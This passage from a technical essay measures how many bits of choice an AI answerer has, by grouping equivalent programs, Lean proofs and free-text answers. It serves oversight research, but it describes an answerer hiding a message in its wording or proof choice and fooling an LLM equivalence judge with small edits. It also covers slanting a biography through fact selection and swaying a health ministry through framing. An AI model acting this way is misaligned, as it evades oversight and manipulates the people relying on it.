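The diagram replaces eight table rows with three questions. (Strictly, a binary decision diagram has only two possible results. This one uses a common extension that allows more.) The computer scientist Randal Bryant showed in 1986 that each function has exactly one such diagram if the order of the questions is fixed and the software removes duplicate parts and questions that make no difference. The 72 functions in the earlier example therefore have 72 different diagrams, so counting diagrams gives 6.17 bits.

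The designer must put the questions in the same order for every program. If the diagram above started with the question about the third element, it would need five questions instead of three. If the designer compared diagrams with different orders, they would treat equivalent programs as different and the count would be too high.

Some functions have no compact diagram. For multiplication, the diagram's size grows exponentially with the number of digits, whatever the order. If the software runs out of memory, the designer has to leave the programs unmerged, which again makes the count too high. A diagram also doesn't show speed or memory use, so the count may be too low for a recipient who can measure these.

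### Proving equivalence with solvers and rewriting rules

A solver can compare two programs without listing their inputs. Software translates both programs into logical formulas, and the solver searches for an input that makes their outputs differ. If it finds one, the programs are different. If it proves that no such input exists, the designer can count them as one answer. If it runs out of time, they stay separate, and the count may be too high.

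Wei compares two programs that count how many of the 64 bits in a number are 1. One loops through the bits, and the other uses a single processor instruction. Testing both on all 2⁶⁴ inputs at a billion per second would take about 585 years. The shorter program came from a superoptimizer, software that searches for the fastest version of a piece of code. The superoptimizer used tests to discard wrong candidates quickly, then formally verified that the two programs were equivalent.

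A solver's proof that two programs are equivalent is reliable only if its formulas match how the programs actually run. For example, the average of x and y is (x + y)/2, which in ordinary arithmetic equals x + (y − x)/2. But if both numbers are 2 billion, x + y is too large for a signed 32-bit integer, so a program that uses the first expression can give a wrong result or fail, while one that uses the second works. If the formulas treat computer integers as unlimited, the solver will find the two programs equivalent, and the count will be too low because it treats two different answers as one.

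Software can also compare two programs by simplifying both with rewriting rules and checking whether the results match. Each rule replaces an expression with an equal one, such as x + x with 2x. However, one simplification sometimes blocks a later one. For example, suppose the rules are "replace a + a with 2a" and "replace (a + b) − b with a". The second rule reduces (x + x) − x to x, but software that starts with the first rule gets 2x − x, which neither rule can simplify.

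An e-graph is a data structure that avoids this by keeping all the versions. It groups expressions the rules have shown to be equal, so x + x and 2x are in one group and either can replace the other. The second rule still applies to the original expression and puts it in the same group as x.

An e-graph merges two expressions only if its rules connect them. Without a rule that multiplication can be done in either order, 2 × x and x × 2 are counted separately and the count is too high. Some sets of rules generate new expressions forever, so the software has to stop at a limit and may miss further merges. A wrong rule can make the count too low by merging programs that behave differently. For example, the rule x/x = 1 fails when x is 0, so using it could merge a program that crashes with one that doesn't.

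### Grouping programs by their outputs on examples

Software that searches for a program often has a few examples of the desired behaviour and must try a huge number of candidates. Many such systems build long expressions out of shorter ones and keep only one expression for each set of outputs on the examples. If the example inputs are 0 and 2, then x + x and x × x both give 0 and 4, so the system keeps only one. This is harmless if the user needs only a program that fits the examples, but the two expressions give different outputs for the input 3.

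Grouping by examples therefore tends to make the count too low. If the tests for the array task include only 000 and 111, the 72 functions fall into 3 × 3 = 9 groups, and the discretion appears to be 3.17 bits instead of 6.17.

More examples help only if they include inputs where the programs differ. Wei describes two functions that round to a whole number. They agree on 1.5, 2.4, −2.6 and 8.1, but for 2.5 one returns 3 because it rounds halves away from zero, and the other returns 2 because it rounds halves to the nearest even number. To find such cases, Wei uses software that chooses test inputs by analyzing both programs. It can still miss a difference, and Wei notes that limits like Rice's theorem rule out a perfect tester.

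Tests can undercount distinct behaviours, and proofs can overcount them. If two deterministic programs give different outputs on a test, they behave differently, so the number of test groups is a lower bound on the number of behaviours. The number of classes left after merging programs proved equivalent is an upper bound. If tests divide 100 programs into 16 groups and proofs reduce them to 20 classes, the true discretion is between 4 and 4.32 bits, and a designer setting a safety limit should use 4.32.

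### Language models as judges of equivalence

A designer might instead ask a language model whether two programs are equivalent. *EquiBench* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) measures how well this works on 2,400 pairs of programs in six categories, each with 200 equivalent and 200 inequivalent pairs. Most of the equivalent pairs come from software that transforms programs without changing their behaviour, while others are different solutions to the same programming-contest problem. Each prompt contains both programs and a definition of equivalence, and the model answers yes or no.

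Wei reports results for 19 models. OpenAI's o4-mini, released in April 2025, had the highest overall accuracy. Guessing would score 50%.

| How the programs in a pair differ | o4-mini | Average of 19 models |
|---|---|---|
| Removed code (C) | 76.2% | 49.0% |
| Reorganised calculation for graphics processors (CUDA) | 60.8% | 53.4% |
| Superoptimised machine instructions (x86-64) | 83.0% | 66.7% |
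| Different contest solutions (Python) | 89.0% | 68.6% |
| Renamed variables (Python) | 96.5% | 78.1% |
| Different solutions and renamed variables (Python) | 88.5% | 68.5% |
| All categories | 82.3% | 64.0% |

Renaming was easiest for the models, but ordinary software can already undo it reliably. The models did worst on programs with very different structures, where a designer would most want help. The contest scores may also overstate the models' ability, since Wei thinks many of the models probably saw these programs in training.

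For counting, the direction of the errors matters more than the accuracy. On the graphics-processor pairs, OpenAI's o3-mini recognised only 27.5% of equivalent programs but 90.5% of inequivalent ones. Most of its mistakes would make the count too high, which is safe. The dangerous mistakes are on the other 9.5% of inequivalent pairs, where it would merge programs that behave differently.

Even a very low rate of wrong merges can ruin a count. On the x86-64 pairs, o3-mini wrongly accepted only 0.5% of the inequivalent ones. Suppose a judge with that error rate compares 1,000 programs, ten for each of 100 different behaviours. The true discretion is log₂ 100 = 6.64 bits. Any two behaviours have 10 × 10 = 100 pairs of programs between them. If the errors are independent, the chance that the judge wrongly accepts at least one of those pairs is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰ ≈ 39%, so each behaviour has a false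 link to about 39 others. Equivalence is transitive, so all programs connected by a chain of links must be merged. All 1,000 programs therefore almost certainly end up in one class, and the count falls to 0 bits.

An answerer could also look for pairs that the judge gets wrong. Wei found that models tend to call programs equivalent when their texts are similar, so a small edit with a large effect is a promising way to fool them. An earlier version of the benchmark paper, also titled *EquiBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of a graphics-processor program with two instructions that made its parallel threads wait for one another. Removing either instruction let some threads read or overwrite data at the wrong time, but o3-mini still judged the program equivalent to a correct one. It recognised both faults after a hint that such instructions were missing.

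Results from 2026 are mixed. Saghatchian and colleagues tested five models on short Python programs with up to five small automated edits. The best, Qwen3-235B, judged 99.69% of pairs correctly. The weakest, GPT-4.1-nano, recognised only 11.64% of equivalent pairs, so it would leave most duplicates unmerged. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (Oza, Govil and colleagues, 2026) found that simple edits sharply reduced the accuracy of leading models. *QuantumSemEval* (Mondal) tested 13 models on quantum programs and found that they detected differences reliably but recognised equivalence much less reliably.

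Code that people wrote independently is a harder test of equivalence judgments than edited copies. *Evaluating Language Models on Cross-Language Code Functional Equivalence* (Sun, Gheyi and Assunção, 2026) uses contest solutions in C++, Java and Python. o4-mini wrongly labelled 5.5% of inequivalent pairs as equivalent on the easiest problems and 33.3% on the hardest. The smaller Mistral-7B labelled nearly every pair as equivalent, so a count based on its labels would be close to 0 bits whatever the programs did.

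Sun and colleagues also ran o4-mini three times on each of 900 pairs, and its verdict changed between runs for 18% of them. They then gave 81 pairs that it had repeatedly misjudged to two newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both were right on the same 19 pairs and wrong on the same 24. All three models therefore share some mistakes, but the figures don't measure the newer models' general accuracy, because the pairs were chosen for being hard for o4-mini.

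Benchmark labels are sometimes wrong, so a model that disagrees with one may be right. Li and colleagues warn that a contest may accept a faulty solution because its tests are too limited, so a pair labelled equivalent may not be. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026) cites a report of mislabelled equivalent pairs in an older dataset, EqBench-C.

It is safer to use a language model to suggest which programs are equivalent than to let it decide. The model picks out programs that are probably equivalent, and the designer merges only those that a solver proves equivalent. A wrong suggestion fails the proof and the programs stay separate, while a missed pair makes the count higher than necessary.

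## Proofs: when two derivations are the same answer

People often have no use for a proof once they know it is correct. Suppose an engineer asks an AI system to prove that a braking controller never locks the wheels, and software checks the proof and reports only "proved". Every valid proof leads to the same report, so the answerer's choice among them carries 0 bits. Logicians use the term "proof irrelevance" for treating all proofs of the same statement as equal.

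Lean, the proof language from the section on length, has this rule built in. *How Far Apart Are Two Proofs?* (Nikolaou, 2026) compares 19 Lean proofs of three theorems, plus three copies with renamed variables. In all 70 pairs of proofs of the same theorem, Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every step, treated the two proofs as equal.

The count is 0 bits only if an observer can see nothing but the word "proved". If the answerer can also refuse, there are two possible outputs, or 1 bit. Checking time can also reveal which proof the answerer gave. When Gu and colleagues shortened machine-written Lean proofs, 28% of them ran at least 1.5 times as fast as before.

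A mathematician who reads the proof for its method receives much more. Nikolaou also wrote five formal proofs that there are infinitely many primes, in a small proof system built for the purpose:

- Euclid's proof supposes that a finite list contains every prime, multiplies the primes together and adds 1. The smallest prime factor of the result can't be on the list, because it would then divide two consecutive numbers.
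- A rearranged version first proves, as a lemma, that every finite list misses some prime.
- A detailed version spells out one step of Euclid's proof.
- Goldbach's proof uses the numbers 3, 5, 17, 257 and so on, each of the form 2^(2ⁱ) + 1. No two of them share a prime factor, so a list of k primes can't include a factor of each of the first k + 1.
- Furstenberg's proof uses topology, the study of open and closed sets. If the list were complete, the set containing only 1 and −1 would be open, but in his topology every non-empty open set is infinite.

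How many different answers these are depends on what the reader wants from them.

| Proofs are equivalent if they have the same | Proofs merged | Classes | Discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | None | 5 | 2.32 bits |
| Normal form | Euclid's and the rearranged version | 4 | 2 bits |
| Main idea, as Nikolaou labels it | All three versions of Euclid's | 3 | 1.58 bits |
| Missing prime | All three versions of Euclid's, and Furstenberg's | 2 | 1 bit |
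| Theorem | All | 1 | 0 bits |

The "missing prime" row treats each proof as a program that takes a finite list of primes and returns one that isn't on it. Given 2, 3, 5 and 7, Euclid's proof returns 2 × 3 × 5 × 7 + 1 = 211, which is prime. Furstenberg's also returns 211, while Goldbach's returns 17. Euclid's and Furstenberg's proofs returned the same prime for all 1,024 lists that Nikolaou tried, but this depends on which member of an infinite set the program picks in one step of Furstenberg's proof. Nikolaou's program picks the first suitable member. If it picks the second, the two proofs return different primes for every list, and the row has three classes instead of two.

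### Hilbert's 24th problem

The mathematician David Hilbert considered adding a 24th problem to the list of 23 open problems he presented in 1900. The historian Rüdiger Thiele found it in Hilbert's notebooks about a century later. It asks for criteria to decide which proof of a theorem is the simplest. Hilbert added that anyone with two proofs of a theorem should keep working until they have reduced one to the other or found which different premises the proofs use. *Mathematical semantics of intuitionistic logic* (2015) treats this added remark as a separate problem, about when two proofs are essentially the same.

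A designer who wants to merge proofs needs to know when two proofs are the same and which proof in each class is simplest. The first determines the number of classes, and the second would give each class a good standard form. Neither problem has a generally accepted solution. Straßburger, in *The Problem of Proof Identity*, calls this embarrassing for proof theory, since mathematicians in most other fields can say when two of their objects are the same.

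### Removing detours

The standard account of sameness goes back to the logician Dag Prawitz. He proposed that two derivations represent the same proof exactly when removing their detours makes them equal, as Došen explains in *Identity of Proofs Based on Normalization and Generality*. The simplest detour is a step that the next step undoes. For example, a derivation may combine proofs of A and B into a proof of "A and B", then conclude A from it. Deleting both steps leaves the original proof of A.

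A lemma creates a longer detour. Suppose a derivation proves the lemma that A implies B, then proves A and concludes B. Inserting the proof of A wherever the lemma's proof assumed A gives a direct proof of B. Normalisation repeats these replacements until no detours remain, leaving the proof's normal form. In Nikolaou's system, seven such steps insert the lemma where it is used, so Euclid's proof and its rearranged version have the same normal form.

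The Curry–Howard correspondence makes normal proofs easy to count. It treats each statement as a type, which describes what a program takes and returns, and each proof as a program of that type. A proof of A→B ("A implies B") is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof of "A and B" is a pair containing a proof of each. Removing a detour from a proof is a step in running the program, such as taking the first member of the pair (a, b) to get a.

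The statement A→A→A, or "if A, then if A, then A", has exactly two normal proofs. A proof of it is a function that takes two proofs of A and returns one. Since A can be any statement, the function can't construct its own proof of A, so it has to return the first or the second. It could also put them into a pair and take one out again, but that is a detour, and normal proofs have no detours. The answerer therefore has log₂ 2 = 1 bit of discretion. With eight assumptions of A instead of two, there are eight normal proofs, or 3 bits.

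Normalisation doesn't always make the count finite. A proof of (A→A)→A→A takes a function f, which turns proofs of A into proofs of A, and a starting proof x. It can return x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on. No application of f is a detour, because nothing undoes it, so there is one normal proof for each natural number. As with padding, a length cap makes the count finite.

### Counting normal proofs by computer

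Choukri-Bey Ben-Yelles solved the counting problem for statements built only with "implies" in his 1979 doctoral thesis. His algorithm determines whether a statement has no normal proofs, a finite number or infinitely many, and lists them if the number is finite. It can stop searching at a fixed depth because any sufficiently deep proof contains a part that can be repeated to produce infinitely many more proofs, like the application of f above.

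For some statements, counting letters can rule out a second normal proof. *The Yoneda Reduction of Polymorphic Types (Extended Version)* (2019) cites a result about balanced statements, in which each letter appears exactly once as something the proof receives and once as something it has to supply. If a balanced statement built with "implies" has a proof, it has exactly one normal proof. For example, the only normal proof of (A→B)→(B→C)→A→C applies the first function and then the second, so the answerer has 0 bits of discretion.

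Statements with "or" are harder. Scherer and Rémy's *Which simple types have a unique inhabitant?* gives an algorithm that finds no proof, one proof or two different proofs, and stops at two because that settles whether the proof is unique. A search can produce infinitely many equivalent proofs without reaching a different one, so listing proofs and deleting duplicates wouldn't work. For instance, a proof can derive "X or Y", consider the two cases, then derive the same "X or Y" and repeat the process. The algorithm avoids this by splitting into cases as soon as it can derive an "or", and only once for each.

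The algorithm also has to limit how many copies of an assumption it keeps. Scherer and Rémy prove that two copies are enough to find two different proofs if they exist, and that n copies are enough to find n. They intend the algorithm for programming tools, which could write a piece of code automatically when its type permits only one program. In that case an AI answerer would have nothing to choose, and the designer could leave the answerer out.

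### Normal forms that are too long to write

Removing lemmas can make a proof enormously longer. A proof of (A→A)→A→A, for example, can define a function f₁ that applies f twice, then f₂ that applies f₁ twice, and so on up to f₃₀₀. These 300 definitions fit on a few pages. But f₃₀₀ applies f 2³⁰⁰ ≈ 2 × 10⁹⁰ times, and the normal form includes every application written out, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Straßburger mentions one-page proofs that also become larger than the universe when their lemmas are removed.

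Software therefore can't always use the normal form to enforce merging. The number of classes can still be large. If a proof may use or skip each of the 300 functions, there are 2³⁰⁰ normal forms, which is 300 bits of discretion, though most of them are too long to print. A length cap on the original text still limits the count.

Straßburger argues that two proofs should never count as the same if their sizes differ by more than a polynomial factor, and that a computer should be able to test sameness in polynomial time. Normalisation fails the first requirement.

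Even a short normal form can leave out what a reader wanted. The logician Solomon Feferman objected that a proof which derives a particular case from a general theorem contains more information than the normalised proof, which omits the theorem. Prawitz replied that a proof is the result of certain operations and not a collection of sentences. When measuring discretion, whether the two proofs count as the same answer depends on the recipient. Someone who reads the original text can use the general theorem elsewhere, so for them the proofs are different answers.

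### Comparing how general two proofs are

The mathematician Joachim Lambek suggested a different test at about the same time as Prawitz. It compares how far we can generalise each derivation by giving different names to occurrences of the same letter, without changing the rules used. For A→A→A, the proof that returns its first input also proves A→B→A, while the proof that returns its second input also proves A→B→B. These statements are different, so the proofs differ in generality and the count is again 1 bit.

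For (A→A)→A→A, generality gives a finite count:

- The proof that never applies f also proves (A→B)→C→C.
- The proof that applies f once also proves (A→B)→A→B.
- A proof that applies f two or more times feeds the output of f back into f, so all the letters have to match and no generalisation is possible.

That makes three classes, or 1.58 bits. A statement of propositional logic, which has only "and", "or", "not" and "implies", contains finitely many letters, which can match in only finitely many ways, so generality always gives a finite count. But generality also merges a proof that applies f twice with one that applies it a million times, so 1.58 bits is a limit only if the merging is enforced.

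Two proofs can also be the same under normalisation but different under generality. Došen gives the example of two derivations of "(A→A) and (A→A)". One proves A→A once, as a lemma, and uses it for both halves, while the other proves each half separately. Normalisation makes them equal by copying the lemma's proof into both places. But the separate proofs could use different letters to prove "(A→A) and (B→B)", which the shared lemma can't do. Došen thinks this casts some doubt on normalisation as an account of when proofs are the same. The two tests agree only for limited parts of logic, such as statements built with "and" alone.

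A designer might add a rule to normalisation so that more proofs count as the same. For logic with "and" and "implies", Došen reports that any such rule makes all proofs of the same statement equal, provided that the rule also holds inside larger proofs. Suppose the designer equates the two proofs of A→A→A, which are functions that take two proofs of A and return the first or the second. Given any two proofs a and b of the same statement, one function returns a and the other returns b, so a and b must also be equal, and every count falls to 0 bits.

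In classical logic, which mathematicians ordinarily use, all proofs of a statement can become equivalent without any extra rule. In Gerhard Gentzen's system for it, a derivation can join two proofs a and b of the same statement through a lemma that neither needs. Removing the lemma can leave either a or b. If both results are equivalent to the joined derivation, then a and b are equivalent to each other, and every count is again 0 bits. A rule that always keeps a would avoid this, but Došen regards such choices as arbitrary. He finds generality more promising here because it can distinguish the joined derivation from both a and b.

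### Drawing proofs as graphs

Many derivations differ only in the order of steps that don't depend on one another. Ten independent steps can come in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, which is 21.8 bits. Straßburger gives a formula in which A justifies both B and C, which together justify D. He writes several derivations of it in different proof systems and argues that they all express this same argument.

A graph can represent a proof without recording the order in which rules were applied. A proof net, for example, shows the theorem with links between matching letters. Proof nets work best for linear logic, in which a proof must use each assumption exactly once. In classical logic, a proof can use an assumption several times or ignore it. Combinatorial proofs, which Dominic Hughes introduced, handle this with a graph that pairs each use of a letter with a use of its negation, and a map from these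 uses to letters in the theorem. The map shows which assumptions the proof uses repeatedly or not at all. Straßburger considers combinatorial proofs a first step towards solving the problem of when two proofs are the same.

Reordering steps directly is less practical, because deciding whether two derivations differ only in the order of their rules can be PSPACE-complete, according to a result Straßburger cites. That makes it at least as hard as the NP-complete problems in the section on length. The existing tests also work only on proofs written in the same system. If the answerer may choose among four proof systems and the recipient can see which one it used, the choice adds at most 2 bits.

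### What happens with real Lean proofs

Mathematicians often agree that two proofs share an idea, but normalisation doesn't reliably match their judgement. Straßburger reports that removing all the lemmas from Furstenberg's proof yields Euclid's, though most mathematicians would call the two very different. In Nikolaou's five-proof comparison, the normal forms of these two proofs differ because the software leaves the library's lemmas in place. Normalising everything merges proofs that mathematicians would separate, but leaving library lemmas in place can keep variants of one proof apart.

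The second problem is severe in Lean. Nikolaou rewrote one proof of each of the three theorems without changing its idea, for example by splitting a proof about √2 into two lemmas. None of the rewritten proofs had the same normal form as its original. For √2, the two normal forms differed in size (12,836 and 9,673 parts), mostly because Lean's automated tools had filled in the details differently. No two of the 19 proofs shared a normal form, so merging by normal form would not have lowered the count.

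Comparing the library results that each proof relies on, directly or indirectly, worked better. It matched each rewritten proof with its original and kept all the others apart. For the seven Lean proofs about primes, this lowers the count from 2.81 to 2.58 bits. It still separates Euclid's proof from its more detailed version, though Nikolaou considers them the same argument. It could also merge proofs that use the same results in different ways, so the count isn't a safe upper limit.

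Whether two proofs are independent can also be hard to see. One of the seven derives the theorem from the fact that the sum 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/5 + 1/7 + …, over all primes, grows without limit. Lean's library proves that fact through a chain of results that includes Euclid's theorem, so a designer would be wrong to count the proof as an independent route to the theorem, even though it looks nothing like Euclid's. Nikolaou's comparisons involve few proofs, and he decided himself which ones share an idea. He has prepared a survey to test his labels against other mathematicians' judgements.

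Training affects how many different proofs an AI system tends to produce. Gu and colleagues trained their proof-shortening model in several ways, including expert iteration, in which the model learns from its own successful attempts, and reinforcement learning, in which it receives a reward for each valid shorter proof. They measured how much the model shortened proofs from two problem sets, miniF2F and the harder PutnamBench.

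| Problems and training | Average reduction, one attempt | Average reduction, best of 32 |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, expert iteration | 49.0% | 72.3% |
| miniF2F, reinforcement learning | 63.6% | 70.9% |
| PutnamBench, expert iteration | 8.2% | 26.3% |
| PutnamBench, reinforcement learning | 14.9% | 21.1% |

After reinforcement learning, single attempts were better, but 31 further attempts helped much less. Gu and colleagues attribute this to less varied output. On miniF2F, the proofs might instead have been close to their shortest possible length, but that can't explain the PutnamBench results, where expert iteration found shorter proofs in 32 attempts. Less varied output doesn't lower the answerer's capacity, since the checker still accepts every proof it accepted before.

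Nikolaou suggests measuring variety directly by reporting how many different proofs a system finds in k attempts. If 64 attempts produce proofs in five classes that the designer counts as different, the answerer has at least log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits of discretion. More attempts, or an answerer trying to send a signal, might produce proofs in other classes.

Shortening proofs doesn't reliably merge equivalent ones. Lean checks only that the shorter text proves the same theorem, so the model may replace one argument with another, and two versions of a single argument may end up as different short texts. Long proofs also stay long after repeated shortening, which cut the average length on PutnamBench from 1,468 tokens to 811.

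### Equivalent proofs and equivalent statements

All these methods assume that the theorem is fixed. If the answerer translates an English question into Lean, it also chooses the formal statement. Proof irrelevance doesn't merge proofs of different statements. For example, an answerer asked to prove that there are infinitely many primes could prove that every number has a larger prime, or that no finite set contains all the primes. If the checker accepts four such versions and the recipient sees which one the answerer proved, the choice carries 2 bits even if nobody sees the proof.

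Treating two statements as equivalent whenever each implies the other merges too much, because any two proven statements trivially imply each other. By this test, "1 + 1 = 2" would be equivalent to "there are infinitely many primes".

Došen describes a stricter test, isomorphism, which requires a proof in each direction such that following one with the other, in either order, leads back to the starting point. "A and B" is isomorphic to "B and A", since swapping a pair twice restores it. "A and A" is not isomorphic to A, although each implies the other. Going from "A and A" to A keeps only one of the two proofs in the pair, say a from (a, b), and going back produces (a, a). Isomorphism depends on a prior account of when two proofs are the same, so the disagreements between normalisation and generality affect this test too.

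Neither test shows that a formal statement means what the user asked. Any statement that begins "if x is greater than 1 and less than 0" can be proved in Lean, because no number meets that condition. Nikolaou describes 721 machine-written mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026, in which about 42% of the main results have Lean versions. Lean can check those proofs, but a person still has to confirm that each formal statement matches the claim. Comparing proofs helps find mismatches only indirectly, for example when a proof relies on parts of the library that seem irrelevant to the theorem.

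The designer can remove this freedom by writing the formal statement before the answerer replies, so that the answerer chooses only the proof.

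## Free-text answers: grouping by meaning

Software can run a program or check a proof, but it has no comparable procedure for working out what an English sentence means. Designers who want to count meanings therefore rely on language models to judge which sentences say the same thing. The best-known method comes from research on hallucinations, which are fluent but false statements by AI systems. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced a measure called semantic entropy, and *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) developed it further. A system is probably guessing if its answers to the same question keep changing in meaning, but probably not if only the wording changes.

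The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the system the same question several times, typically ten, with some randomness in how it picks its words.
2. Compare each new answer with the first member of every existing group. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. If a language model judges that the two answers entail each other, the new answer joins the group. If it fits no group, it starts its own.
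3. Add up the probabilities that the system gave to the answers in each group, and scale the totals so that they sum to 1.
4. Compute the entropy of these totals.

If the probabilities aren't available, Farquhar and colleagues use each group's share of the sampled answers instead.

Suppose a user asks for a capital city in Africa, and ten samples give these sentences:

| Meaning | Sentences | Share |
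|---|---|---|
| Cairo | "Cairo." "It's Cairo." "One is Cairo." "Cairo is an African capital." "An African capital is Cairo." | 0.5 |
| Nairobi | "Nairobi." "One is Nairobi." "Nairobi is one." | 0.3 |
| Accra | "Accra." "Accra is one." | 0.2 |

The semantic entropy is

0.5 × log₂(1/0.5) + 0.3 × log₂(1/0.3) + 0.2 × log₂(1/0.2) = 1.49 bits.

Without grouping, ten different sentences would give log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. (Papers on semantic entropy often use natural logarithms, so their figures need dividing by 0.693. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, merging "Paris" and "It's Paris" lowers the entropy from 0.94 to 0.33, which is from 1.36 to 0.47 bits.)

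The answerer's discretion is larger than any of these figures. Africa has more than 50 capitals, too many for ten samples to cover, so even a count of meanings gives at least log₂ 50 = 5.64 bits. An answerer that always replied "Cairo" would have a semantic entropy of 0 but the same freedom to choose. The grouping is also done only in the analysis, so the recipient still gets the answerer's wording.

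The method works fairly well for its original purpose of finding errors. Farquhar and colleagues tested it on 30 combinations of models and tasks, and scored each method by the chance that it gives a random correct answer higher confidence than a random incorrect one. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, found that variation in phrasing within one meaning is only weakly correlated with whether the answer is right, so error detection loses little by ignoring it. A measure of discretion has to include phrasing, though, because an answerer could hide a message in it.

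### How well models judge equivalence

The second step is the hardest. Kuhn and colleagues labelled 300 answers by hand and found that their entailment model judged equivalence correctly 92.7% of the time on one set of questions and 95.5% on another. But Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, argue that the comparisons between answers are the weak point, and that researchers have focused instead on better ways to summarise them.

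Two kinds of judge were tested on 1,000 pairs of answers per experiment. Entailment models gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs that state the same fact at different lengths, such as "It is Paris." and a longer sentence naming Paris as the French capital. The other kind of judge compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent texts, with similar lists for related texts. A general-purpose embedding model gave an average similarity of 0.91 to pairs that contradicted each other because they differed only in the key fact. Entailment models therefore tend to make the count too high, and embeddings too low.

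Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement judge that reads the question together with each answer. Using it in existing methods improved error detection in 120 of 126 settings, and the best version scored 0.76 on average, against 0.68 for the best earlier method. But their training data assume that all correct answers to a question mean the same thing. That is reasonable for "What is the capital of France?" but not for "Name a capital city in Africa", where it would teach the model that Cairo and Nairobi are equivalent. Discretion matters when a question has several right answers, so a designer should test this judge on such questions before relying on it.

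Ordinary entailment models also fail on code. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) found that these models put most programs into a single group even when the programs behaved differently. The same procedure worked much better when a large language model judged whether two programs would give the same outputs.

### When the judgments don't form groups

Comparing each answer only with the first member of a group reduces the number of comparisons from 45 to 14 for the ten sentences about capitals, if they arrive in the order of the table. Farquhar and colleagues justify this shortcut on the grounds that equivalence is transitive, so an answer that matches one member of a group should match them all. This would hold for perfect two-way entailment, but a model's judgments may not be transitive, so an answer judged to match the first member may not be judged to match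 the others.

For long texts, Farquhar and colleagues use a looser test because their entailment model missed too many equivalent answers. Two answers count as the same if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. Under this test, the number of groups can depend on the order of the answers. Suppose three answers about when a television service launched are "1998", "1 October 1998" and "2 October 1998". Each full date entails the year, so both match "1998", but the two dates contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, both dates join its group, which makes one group and 0 bits. If "1 October 1998" comes first, the year joins its group and the other date starts a second group, which makes 1 bit.

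*Intent Factored Generation* (2025) removes the dependence on order by grouping any two answers that a chain of matches connects. In the example, that merges all three answers, including the two contradictory dates. This method never gives more groups than the shortcut, so it is the wrong choice for a designer who needs an upper limit. A more cautious rule merges a chain only if every pair in it passes the test, and otherwise keeps all its members separate. Under this rule, the three launch dates count as 1.58 bits in any order.

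Intransitive judgments can also reveal errors. If equivalence is supposed to be transitive and a judge matches A with B and B with C but not A with C, at least one of the three verdicts must be wrong. A designer can look for such cases without knowing the right answers, although a judge whose mistakes are consistent with one another will pass.

It is unclear how often current models fail in this way when they judge meaning. Yanaka, Mineshima and Inui (2021), in *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality*, found that entailment models of the time didn't combine inferences reliably. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) studied newer language models that compared the quality of texts. Most of the models' intransitive judgments had the form "A ties with B, B ties with C, but A and C differ". Such judgments can be sensible, because small differences add up. Small differences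 in meaning can also add up. "The bridge will almost certainly close" means nearly the same as "will very probably close", which means nearly the same as "will probably close", and a few more steps lead to "might close".

### The question decides what counts as the same

Kuhn and colleagues give the entailment model the question along with each answer, because an answer may not be a statement on its own. "Paris" entails "The capital of France is Paris" only as a reply to a particular question.

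Even then, the right grouping can be debatable. In one test, Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave 1 October 1998 and others gave only the year. The software treated these as different meanings and wrongly flagged the answer as a probable error. If the user had asked only for the year, the day would have been irrelevant and the count would have been 0 bits. For a lawyer checking a contract deadline, an answer with the day differs from one without it.

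In longer answers, the system also chooses which facts to include, so two passages can share some facts and differ in others. Farquhar and colleagues handle biographies by splitting each one into separate claims, turning each claim into questions, and measuring how consistently the system answers them. This method suits a search for errors, but it doesn't measure the choice of facts. If a checker accepts any five of ten true facts about a politician, there are 252 possible selections (7.98 bits), or 30,240 (14.88 bits) if order matters. An answerer could pick the five most flattering facts or the five most damaging, and every claim in both biographies would pass a consistency test.

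### Same facts, different effect

Two answers can state the same facts and still lead readers to different decisions. In a classic 1981 experiment, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman told participants that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and asked them to choose between two programmes. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Another group read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. They were told that 400 people would die under the first, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. In the first group, 72% chose the first programme, compared with 22% in the second. A 2014 replication at 36 sites found the same pattern, but a weaker effect.

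If 600 lives are at stake, "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" entail each other, so the standard procedure puts them in one group and counts 0 bits. But an answerer advising a health ministry would have one bit of discretion in choosing between the two wordings, and could use it to change the ministry's decision.

The psychologist David Mandel has objected that readers may take "200 people will be saved" to mean "at least 200", in which case the two descriptions weren't equivalent. This makes little difference for counting discretion, because either the entailment test missed a difference in meaning or sameness of meaning wasn't a strict enough test. Either way, the designer can count the two wordings separately, or have software deliver a fixed sentence that gives both numbers: "200 people will live and 400 will die."

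### Grading similarity instead of grouping

If answers shade into one another, strict groups may seem too crude. Some measures instead give each pair of answers a similarity between 0 (unrelated) and 1 (identical) and calculate an effective number of answers, which need not be a whole number. The mathematician Tom Leinster and the ecologist Christina Cobbold proposed a family of such measures in 2012 to count species in an ecosystem. In the simplest version, if answer i has probability pᵢ and the similarity of answers i and j is sᵢⱼ, then

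effective number = 1 / Σ pᵢ pⱼ sᵢⱼ, with one term for every ordered pair, including each answer paired with itself.

The sum is the average similarity of two answers drawn at random. For two equally likely answers with similarity s, the sum is ¼ × (1 + 1 + s + s) = (1 + s)/2, so the effective number is 2/(1 + s). This is 2 when the answers are unrelated (s = 0) and falls to 1 when they are identical (s = 1).

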